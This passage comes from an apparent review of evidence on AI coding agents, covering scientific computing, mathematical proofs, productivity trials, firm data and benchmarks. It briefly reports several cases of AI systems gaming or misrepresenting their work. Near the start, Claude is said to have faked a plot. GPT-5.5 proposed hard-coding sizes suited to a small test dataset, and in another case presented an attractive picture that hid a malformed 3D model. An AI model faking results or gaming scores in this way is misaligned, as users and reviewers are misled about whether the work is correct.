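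Schwartz used GPT and Gemini as additional reviewers, and they caught some of Claude's mistakes. But he found a few cases where all three models had missed the same terms, so agreement between models from different companies is useful evidence, but not proof, that a result is correct. Claude also kept returning to textbook conventions after writing down the unusual ones it was supposed to use, as the frequency explanation predicts.

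The final plot looked much like the one Claude had faked. The project took two weeks instead of the year Schwartz considers usual, but a less expert user could have stopped at the convincing draft.

### A cosmology solver and other new code

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a project whose supervisor was not an expert in the subject but had a reference implementation. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts patterns in the radiation from the early universe, as the established programs CAMB and CLASS do. Unlike CLASS, the new program also had to calculate how its predictions change when the inputs change.

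Claude tested its work against CLASS. The target was agreement within 0.1%, about how closely CLASS and CAMB agree with each other. Over a few days, the main outputs came within 1% of CLASS, but the program was still too inaccurate under some conditions for scientists to rely on it.

For a while, Claude tested only one set of cosmological parameters, so it could not detect errors that appeared with other values. It also confused conventions for writing the equations and spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted immediately. Mishra-Sharma followed the record of changes and could redirect Claude when necessary. CLASS made up for much of Claude's missing expertise, but only where Claude compared its own program with CLASS.

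Agents can also bring habits from ordinary software into scientific code. *Writing scientific code using agents*, a post from the Fred Hutch cancer research centre in Seattle, warns that Claude often writes programs that replace missing or invalid inputs with defaults. If the requested statistical model is missing, for instance, the program may use the first one available. A website should keep running when something goes wrong, but an analysis that does so can produce a wrong result without warning. The post recommends telling the agent to make the program stop with a clear message. It also suggests testing the fast version of a program against a slow one simple enough to be obviously correct.

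In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, a research programmer reports using a coding agent to add a new mathematical solver in four days instead of an estimated two months. The programmer didn't know the algorithm well, but the results were easy to check because the new solver was supposed to give exactly the same answers as an existing one, and the project already had tests covering many situations.

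### The matrix multiplication proof

The strongest evidence that AI can succeed on novel problems comes from mathematics. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ operations. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can approach for very large matrices. Many researchers expected it to be 2.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method also works when each entry is a block of numbers, so one can apply it repeatedly to large matrices. This gives an exponent of log 7/log 2, or about 2.81. Decades of further work reduced the bound to about 2.371.

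In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof did not spell out an algorithm, but Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed one. His method obtains c + 2 polynomial products from only c multiplications, at the cost of making the polynomials slightly longer. Repeating this step gives any exponent above:

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

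The numerator accounts for the longer polynomials and the denominator for the extra products. The formula gives 2.367 for c = 10, 2.261 for c = 100, and 2.251 for c = 1,000. For small x, log(1 + x) is close to x, so as c grows the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2 and the whole expression approaches 9/4. The algorithm has no practical use, because it would save time only on impossibly large matrices.

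Other mathematicians also confirmed the bound. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended it from complex numbers to every field (a number system with the usual rules of arithmetic) and showed that the same ingredients could not produce a bound below 9/4. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gave another explicit construction.

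On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can beat 9/4, so ω is exactly 9/4. A system that favoured the common answer would have tried to show that ω is 2. OpenAI also formalised the exponent result in Lean. Go Check Yourself (2026) reports that by 5 December its audit had rebuilt the Lean code behind a central step and run it through two separate checkers.

In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) read the theorem as stated in Lean and found that it covers methods using addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division. An older theorem by Strassen shows that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

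Maier notes that in October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in the same collection of AI-generated mathematics after a sign error came to light, and that none of them had been formalised.

These proofs do not show how often the method works. In August, OpenAI released ten earlier proofs and said each had cost under $2,000. Willison pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

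### Searching for programs with an automatic score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, makes discoveries by trial and error. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic scorer runs each version, and the system builds on the versions that score best. This can work even if most proposals are bad, as long as the scorer reliably identifies the good ones.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when applying Strassen's method twice. A member of the Lean community checked the formula by expanding it with algebra software and comparing the result with ordinary matrix multiplication. The two expressions match when the matrix entries are left as variables, so the formula works for all 4-by-4 complex matrices.

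Researchers later used AlphaEvolve to help lower the bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177, in work cited by *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026). OpenAI's proof, which started from a different idea, lowered it by about 0.12. An automatic score makes it easy to refine a known approach, but a person or an AI still has to find a better one.

An agent can also improve its score by sacrificing qualities the score doesn't measure. In the hifiasm project, GPT-5.5's early proposals included reducing the number of error-correction rounds and hard-coding data structure sizes to suit the small test dataset. The project's author, Suyash Shringarpure, changed the instructions to prevent such changes and tested later versions on larger datasets the agent had not used. The best version cut the running time by 25.1% on simulated data and by 14.7% on real human data.

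### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. A formal proof can cover every input that its statement allows, not just the inputs somebody tests, but such work used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

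The proofs guarantee only the properties they state. For one library, they show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The faulty program for the heated rod could pass such a proof, because leaving a term out of an equation does not cause a memory error. To rule out the mistake, somebody would also have to state the correct heat equation and require a proof that the program solves it.

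## Trials, firm records and surveys of productivity

Most time savings that companies and project teams report depend on someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken without an agent. A randomised trial avoids the need for that estimate. Researchers randomly choose which tasks people may do with AI, then compare how long the two sets of tasks take.

### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 programmers who took part had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

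Each participant listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's models. They recorded their own working time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

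The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts predicted larger savings, with machine learning specialists forecasting 38% and economists 39%.

The raw average times differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI were also slightly harder, judging by the forecasts made before the coin flip. The 19% figure corrects for this difference. Its confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39% longer. AI therefore probably slowed these developers down, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

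The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times without AI and 0.64 with it. But they misjudged the difference AI would make, perhaps because the work seemed easier. One developer said that it "felt like less effort" with AI, though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

### Which tasks slowed the developers most

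Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' optimism about the AI. They were free to work without it on any task, but had little reason to do so if they believed it was saving them time.

Another cause was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its code. One developer worked with AI for at least an hour and then discarded all of the results. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing visible on the screen.

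The models also lacked information that the developers had never written down. One developer cited a line that had to stay in the code for compatibility with older versions, a requirement the model had no way to detect. This fits the specification explanation. The size of the projects added to the difficulty, because the tools sometimes made unrelated edits in large files.

The fifth cause was the developers' own familiarity with the work. AI slowed them more on the types of task they rated themselves experienced in, and on tasks they could do without consulting documentation. These ratings describe what the developer knew, not what was common in the model's training data, so the result does not necessarily contradict the claim that AI helps most with familiar work.

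The time a developer saves depends on both how well the AI performs and how quickly the developer could do the task alone. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes with AI. An expert who could do it alone in 50 minutes takes 20% longer, while a newcomer who would need two hours saves half the time. One participant, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in saving or sharing code) for the first time, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

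The trial therefore can't separate routine work from novel work as the claim defines them. A developer may know by heart a specialised algorithm that hardly appears in public code, or be new to something that thousands of websites do. Becker and colleagues also warned that they had too little data to draw firm conclusions about subgroups of tasks. But the projects had strict code review, so few wrong solutions probably counted as finished, which is an advantage over most of the later evidence.

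### Trials with simpler tasks

Earlier trials had mostly found that AI saved time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with a trial of GitHub Copilot, in which developers hired through a freelancing site wrote a basic JavaScript web server 56% faster with the tool (confidence interval 21% to 89%). The server had to pass tests that the developers could see. The task was familiar, easy to check and fully specified, so the frequency, checking and specification explanations all predict a gain. The trial used only one task, so it could not compare routine work with anything else.

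A much larger trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. It found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior developers, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). Senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing, which agrees with METR's finding on familiarity. But the main measure was the number of pull requests, which can rise if people split the same work into smaller pieces. Both trials used models no more capable than GPT-4.

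### METR's follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. By February 2026 the researchers had concluded that the data were an unreliable guide to AI's effect, for reasons they explained in Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

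The table gives the estimates from both trials. A negative number means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The returning developers' interval also overlaps slightly with the first trial's. The apparent change from 19% slower to 18% faster is therefore weak evidence of how much the tools improved.

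The main problem was a selection effect. The design required developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused. One participant compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people.

Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks, on which AI would save 90% of the time, makes AI look less useful.

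Some developers did not finish tasks they had submitted when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers mainly gave up on long tasks, the completed no-AI tasks would be unusually quick, and AI would look slower by comparison.

Agents also made it harder for participants to report how long a task had taken if they did other work while the agent ran. A developer might instruct an agent for 5 minutes, work on something else for 40 and then review the result for 10. The task would take 55 minutes from start to finish but only 15 minutes of the developer's attention.

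METR (2026) concluded that AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026 and that its own estimates were likely too low. Because of selection effects, it could not tell by how much.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained the most saved an estimated 25%.

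These estimates have no confidence intervals, and TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference. The threshold also mixes expected benefit with task length. A task forecast to take 10 hours without AI and 8.9 with it counts as high-benefit, with an expected saving of only 11%, while one forecast to shrink from 50 minutes to 5 doesn't, despite an expected saving of 90%. This split can't show whether the developers expected more from AI on routine work, though their expectations may contain useful information.

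METR listed several possible replacements for its design, including shorter and better-paid experiments and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. It also considered giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would let researchers separate routine from novel work. They could choose matched pairs of tasks in advance and check the answers against known solutions. The experiment would be less realistic, however, because developers would no longer be doing their own work.

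### Estimating savings from transcripts

METR (2026) also tried to measure time savings without asking anyone to give up AI. For this exploratory analysis, it collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of successful work. METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, estimated from when they typed messages.

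The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats each as a rough upper limit on how much more productive that person was. Compared with 34 human estimates, the model's estimates were often off by a factor of two or three, and were more often too high than too low.

The transcripts also cover only the work that people chose to give to Claude. Suppose someone spends four hours a day coding four times as fast with AI and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't affect. The day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall speedup is 20/8, or 2.5 times.

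Some of the work would never have been done by hand, including about three and a half of the eight pull requests that one staff member examined. Counting the hours such work would have taken by hand overstates the benefit if nobody needed it much.

The method has a more serious weakness for numerical work, because the model was instructed to count a task as a success if the user moved to a new topic without complaining. Suppose Claude spends one hour writing a simulation that would have taken an engineer five. If the simulation crashes and the user abandons it, the hour counts as wasted, which lowers the estimate. If the simulation leaves out a term and the user doesn't notice, the same hour counts as a fivefold saving, so the error raises the estimate.

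### How much faster people feel

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful their output had become). The median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the value question.

The time AI saves can differ from the value it adds when it changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use an agent to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. This saves a lot of time, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

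Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. This may be because they knew about the first trial, but they may also do different work or have overcorrected.

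Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The developers in METR's first trial expected a similar gain in speed at that time. They predicted that AI would cut task time by 24%, which means working about 1.3 times as fast, but the trial measured a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so the comparison doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but it shows that a believable, widely shared estimate can come from people who have never compared their work with and without AI.

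The sample is also unlikely to be typical. Many participants came from METR's professional networks, and only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied. The survey included 129 academics and PhD students, but its questions about gains covered all of a person's work, so the answers can't be used to compare gains on routine and novel tasks.

In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of surveyed developers said that AI tools had made them more productive. Logs showed that the number of characters typed had risen faster among AI users than among non-users. But such logs don't necessarily show whether developers are right about their productivity, because they may type more when correcting the AI's mistakes and less when they delegate well.

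### More code, but little more finished software

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, of which a typical study used about five. Two studies may therefore disagree because one counts code and the other counts finished products.

Chen and Stratton (2026) measured both in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and progress on tasks in Jira, a widely used program for tracking work.

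The firms had adopted AI tools at different times, so early adopters could be compared with later ones, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts an agent in March and a similar firm adopts one in September. By summer, the first firm's monthly pull requests have risen from 100 to 130 and the second's from 100 to 105. The second firm's rise of 5 is an estimate of how much the first firm's would have risen without the agent, so the agent's estimated effect is 30 minus 5, or 25 pull requests a month.

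The estimate is right only if the two firms would otherwise have followed the same path. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long each firm took to complete legal approval, security checks and pilot projects. A firm that bought agents because it was about to start a large project would break this assumption.

| Measure | Effect of coding assistants | Effect of coding agents |
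|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not statistically significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not statistically significant | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects in Jira | Small rise, not statistically significant | Small rise, not statistically significant |

For agents, the data rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. Even at that limit, firms would be submitting about 10% more pull requests for each finished task (1.23/1.12 ≈ 1.10). Chen and Stratton found no increase in how long a typical task should take an engineer, so larger tasks probably don't explain the difference.

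They attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. A greater volume of code could by itself explain the longer reviews, because changes would wait in a queue, but it would not obviously explain why a larger share needed revision. The increase in revisions suggests that the changes were also harder to accept. METR similarly found that maintainers rejected about half of the agent patches that had passed a benchmark's tests.

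Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same pattern among individual programmers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, together raised the number of commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%.

The 180% rise in commits is much larger than the 20% that Chen and Stratton found for agents, but the two figures measure different things. Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm that had adopted a tool, including people who rarely used it. Demirer and colleagues tracked people who used the tools and added up the effects of all three generations of tools.

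AI adoption led to more new releases in popular app stores but no matching rise in downloads or reviews, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. The additional releases may therefore not have brought users more value, and some may resemble the dashboard in METR's example, which was quick to build but not very important.

The same caution applies to figures from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that code is no more verbose than it was before 2025 and that each line is worth as much. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

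None of these records separates routine from novel work. A commit that updates a library and a commit that adds a new equation count equally. A silent error can raise the totals, because the faulty code and its later repair each count as a commit.

### Testing and review habits

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) examined whether agents make developers careless, which would let more errors reach finished software. It compared 11 measures of behaviour before and after agents arrived for each of 669 developers in 103 repositories from the AIDev dataset of agent pull requests. It also followed 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity.

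After adopting agents, developers reviewed code faster, in less detail and more permissively, but developers in repositories without agents changed in the same way, so the agents were probably not the cause. The comparison can't rule out AI as a cause, because some developers in the second group may have used chatbots or autocomplete without leaving any trace in the pull requests.

Agents appeared to improve all three measures of testing slightly and to make pull request descriptions 76.8% longer. Neither change necessarily means that developers checked their work more carefully, since an agent can write both the tests and the descriptions. In the finite element study, agents' own tests often missed the mistakes in their programs.

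Awan studied public repositories, where maintainers may be volunteers, while Chen and Stratton studied companies. This difference may explain why Awan's data show faster reviews while Chen and Stratton found longer ones.

### Results by task, codebase and language

*Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) presented Stanford research on the code histories of about 100,000 developers, with results divided by type of work. AI appeared to raise output by 30–40%, but the gain fell to 15–20% after the researchers allowed for fixing bugs and redoing faulty work.

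The gain depended on both the difficulty of the task and the age of the project:

| | New project | Existing codebase |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task | 30–40% | 15–20% |
| Complex task | 10–15% | 0–10%, sometimes a loss |

METR's first trial used large, old codebases with strict standards, which places it close to the bottom right cell. The Copilot trial's web server belongs in the top left. This makes the large difference between their results less surprising, even though both trials concerned ordinary software.

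Gains also depended on the popularity of the programming language. They were clear in widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, but disappeared or turned into losses in less common ones such as COBOL and Haskell. The frequency explanation predicts this pattern, and the experiments with esoteric languages showed a more extreme version of it. But a company's COBOL programs are often decades old, so the effect of a rare language is hard to separate from that of an old codebase.

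This breakdown comes closer than the other productivity studies to testing the first part of the claim, and the result supports that part. It is weaker evidence for the second part, because a complex change to an old billing system may involve no unusual mathematics, while a short program for a new equation would count as a simple task in a new project. The study also dates from 2025, before agents improved greatly at the end of that year.

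## How to calculate a productivity gain when success depends on the task

If a coding agent saves hours on a login page but adds hours to a new simulation, no single speedup describes both tasks. The average depends on how much of each kind of work a person does, which tasks the data include, and whether the calculation counts errors found later. Invented numbers can illustrate each effect.

### Weighting by time

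Suppose a research programmer works 40 hours a week without AI. Routine coding takes 60% of that time, reviewing code takes 25% and novel numerical work takes 15%. An agent reduces the time spent on routine coding but increases the time spent on the other two, because there is more code to review and the numerical work needs extra debugging.

| Invented example | Hours without the agent | New time as a share of the old | Hours with the agent |
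|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | 24 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| Review | 10 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| Novel numerical work | 6 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Whole week | 40 | 0.705 | 28.2 |

The same work now takes 0.705 times as long as before, so the speedup is 1/0.705, or 1.42. Someone who timed only routine tasks would report 1/0.4, or 2.5. Averaging the three speedups, weighted by the old hours, gives 1.84, which is also too high. The 2.5 raises that average a lot, but the agent can never save more than the 24 hours that routine coding used to take. Even if it did the routine coding instantly, the rest of the week's work would take 18.6 hours, which limits the speedup to 2.15.

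The result also depends on each person's mix of work. A colleague who spends 6 hours on routine coding and 24 on novel numerical work would need 40.8 hours with the same agent, a slowdown of 2%. The two people could describe their experience accurately and still disagree about whether the agent saves time.

Real weights can be less favourable than the invented ones. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Microsoft measures its engineers' productivity, puts writing new code at about 15% of a developer's day, or 25–30% with testing and debugging. A 56% time saving, the largest it cites for a coding task, would save about 8% of the day if it applied only to writing new code, and about 17% if it applied to the full 30%.

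### Tasks missing from the data

Suppose a group of developers has 100 hours of work. An agent cuts the time for half of that work by 60%, from 50 hours to 20, and makes no difference to the other half. With the agent they need 70 hours in total, a true saving of 30%.

Researchers invite the developers to a trial that will randomly choose which tasks they must do by hand. The developers withhold 80% of the work that the agent speeds up, much as some participants in METR's second trial withheld their most promising tasks. The trial then covers only 10 of the 50 hours of work that the agent speeds up, but all 50 hours of the work that it doesn't. With the agent, the 10 hours fall to 4 and the other 50 stay the same. The total falls from 60 hours to 54, so the measured saving is 10%.

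| Share of the faster work withheld (invented) | Measured saving |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% |
| All | 0% |

Randomisation can't fix this bias, because the tasks were left out before it took place. Transcripts of agent sessions have the opposite bias. If the developers used the agent only where it helped, their transcripts would show a saving of 60%. METR's transcript analysis added to this bias by using an experienced engineer's time as the baseline. People tend to do work they specialise in, so they are faster than that baseline.

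If the researchers had a list of the withheld tasks, they could correct the trial's result by applying the measured saving of 60% to all 50 hours of the faster work, which would give the true 30%. This assumes that the withheld tasks would have gained as much as the submitted tasks of the same type.

That assumption can fail when the task types are broad. METR (2026) raised this objection to Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that the Claude chatbot increased productivity by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory had found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. But a translator who saves 80% on the paragraphs given to Claude may not save 80% on all translation. "Routine coding" is similarly broad, and developers will choose the tasks within it that suit the agent best.

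### Counting silent errors

The time saved on a task is not the whole gain if the result may be wrong. A fuller formula is:

expected gain = hours saved − hours spent checking − (chance of an undetected error × hours the error costs)

Suppose an agent saves 10 hours on a simulation but has a 20% chance of making an undetected error that later leads to 60 hours of repeated work. The expected gain is 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2 hours. If an independent check takes 3 hours, including any repairs, and cuts the chance of an undetected error to 4%, the expected gain becomes 10 − 3 − 0.04 × 60 = 4.6 hours.

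Without the check, the agent saves 10 hours on four projects in five and loses 50 hours on the fifth. Most users would truthfully report that it had saved them time. A trial that measured time only until the code was finished would record 10 hours saved on every project.

The share of errors a check misses matters as much as the time it takes. The check in the example misses a fifth of the errors. If it missed three-fifths, the chance of an undetected error would fall only to 12%, and the expected gain would be 10 − 3 − 7.2 = −0.2 hours.

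The same check can waste time on routine work. If the initial chance of an error is 2%, the agent's expected gain is 8.8 hours without the check and about 6.8 with it. With these invented figures, a check that catches four-fifths of the errors saves more time than it takes only if the initial chance is above 6.25%. A team that applies one rule to all its work will therefore check either too much routine code or too little numerical code.

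People make silent errors too. If the scientist working alone had a 5% chance of making the same 60-hour mistake, that would add 3 hours on average. Using the agent without a check would then save 1 hour on average instead of losing 2. A fair comparison requires checking the work people did by hand just as carefully for errors.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Agents also change which tasks people choose. Suppose a scientist spends 1 hour using an agent to compare twelve numerical methods, which would have taken 20 hours by hand. The apparent saving is 19 hours. But if the scientist would have been willing to spend at most 2 hours to get the comparison, the real gain is 1 hour.

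METR separates three quantities that people often call productivity: the speedup on the tasks a person did before AI, the speedup on the tasks the person does now, and the increase in the value of the work. In METR's example, an engineer spends an 8-hour day writing documents, which take 1 hour each, and pull requests, which take 5. AI cuts the time for a pull request to 1 hour. The value of the day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer does best by spending 4 hours on each type of work.

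| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old day | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| New day | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 |

The speedup is 8/4.8, or 1.67, on the old tasks and 24/8, or 3, on the new ones. Value rises from √3.2 to √16, a factor of 2.24. METR shows that under simplifying assumptions the gain in value always lies between the two speedups. The speedup on the old tasks leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster, while the speedup on the new tasks includes work that was not worth the time it used to take. METR calls a task that people do only because AI made it faster a "Cadillac task".

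The ordering holds if people know how much AI speeds up each task and choose their work accordingly. Real choices may not meet this condition, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Silent errors make the condition even less likely to hold, because a scientist who doesn't notice the errors in an agent's simulations will overrate them and ask for too many.

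Some newly feasible work is very valuable, and hours are a poor measure of it for a different reason. If a biologist could never have written a program alone, there is no meaningful estimate of how long it would have taken by hand, so the calculated speedup could be arbitrarily large. It is more useful to estimate what the program is worth.

METR tried to put a price on that by surveying technical workers, and the median respondent said they would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit. It suggested taking away some participants' access for a month, so that the choice isn't hypothetical, and asking employers what compensation they would need.

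### What common measures count

Companies and researchers usually measure output because hours without AI are hard to observe. The usual measures would respond very differently to a silent numerical error:

| Measure | What raises it | Effect of a silent numerical error |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | More text | None at first; the later repair may raise it |
| Merged changes | Changes that somebody accepts | None unless a reviewer notices |
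| Accepted deliverables | Finished work as good as a professional's | None unless an evaluator notices |
| Consistency | Tasks solved on every attempt | Lowers it, if the right answer is known |

None of these includes the time a person spends instructing the agent and checking its work.

Lines of code are the weakest measure. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation whose AI-generated code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase in the annual rate. An employee there could not say how much money the extra lines were worth, and treated the count as a warning sign rather than a target.

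Merged changes should be a better measure of productivity, because somebody decided to keep them. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tested whether merges reflect the quality of the model. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

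Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua suggests that developers mostly gave the agents tasks that the older model could already do. But the share had little room to rise, since both groups merged over 90% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out.

In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge in this sample therefore mainly shows that the author considered the work finished.

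### Accepted deliverables

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a client would accept an AI agent's finished work. It uses 240 freelance projects, mostly from professionals on the platform Upwork, including product designs, architectural plans, videos and data analyses. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare each agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority find the agent's work at least as good.

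| Date of results | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic lists the latest scores, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The rise reflects the test setup as well as better models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents in the mid-2026 tests had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result.

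The success rate in the index also depends on how projects are weighted. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those projects made up only 1.2% of the total price because they were cheaper than average.

The percentage a client saves by using an agent is lower than the agent's automation rate, because the client also pays for failed attempts. Suppose a project costs $200 by hand, and trying an agent and checking its work costs $40. If the attempt fails, the client pays the professional too. The expected cost is $235 at a success rate of 2.5%, $208 at 15.8% and $157 at 41.3%. The agent saves money only if its success rate is above 40/200, or 20%. The $40 is an invented figure, and real attempts can cost far more. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and if an attempt cost that much, the success rate would have to exceed 75% to save money.

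Whether evaluators accept work depends on what they can see. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed, which anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tested put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.3%.

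The index provides little evidence about the claim itself, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end development, the programming behind a website or app that users don't see, as too hard to evaluate on their platform. Much scientific code is also hard to evaluate, since a client might not notice for months that a temperature map is wrong.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) applied a similar standard to tasks from Epoch AI. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees.

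### Consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models answer easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that 16 answers, four to each variant in a family, are all correct. Like Pass^3, it requires every attempt to succeed, but it also varies the task slightly.

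The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Small differences between models on single tries became large on the strict score. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on single tries (97.8% to 91.2%) and by 29.4 points on the strict score (92.4% to 63.0%).

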